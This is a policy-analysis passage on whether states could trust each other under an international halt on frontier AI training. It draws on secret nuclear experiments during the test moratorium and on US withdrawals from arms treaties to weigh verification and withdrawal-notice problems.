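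The American government also kept secrets during the nuclear test halt. Between January 1960 and August 1961, scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments in which a small amount of nuclear material briefly began to react. The fission released less energy than a pound of explosive, and President Eisenhower had decided that such experiments did not count as weapons tests. The government did not tell the public about them until years later. A Soviet official who had found out at the time might well have called them cheating. An AI halt would lead to similar disputes over small or specialised training runs, so the definition of a forbidden run would have to be very clear.

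The United States has often withdrawn from agreements openly. It left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. It left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. Presidents made these decisions without a vote in Congress. The Iranian case shows that a state can pass inspections and still lose the promised benefits.

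A foreign government therefore has to judge both whether the other state is cheating now and whether it will still be keeping its promise in a few years. The United States is easier to trust not to cheat, because a secret training project there would have to stay hidden from reporters, legislators and disgruntled employees. It looks less dependable over several years, because a new president will take office in January 2029 and could reverse whatever Trump agrees to. Xi may still be in power then, which gives foreign governments fewer future leaders to worry about, but nobody in China could easily stop him from changing his mind.

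Verification helps mainly with the first doubt. For the second, states often agree to give notice before withdrawing, and the missile defence treaty required six months. Six months is a long time at the frontier of AI, and the notice would protect a rival only if it had kept enough chips and staff ready to resume. Both sides would then spend money to stay ready, and each would see the other's preparations as a reason to doubt that it meant to continue the halt.
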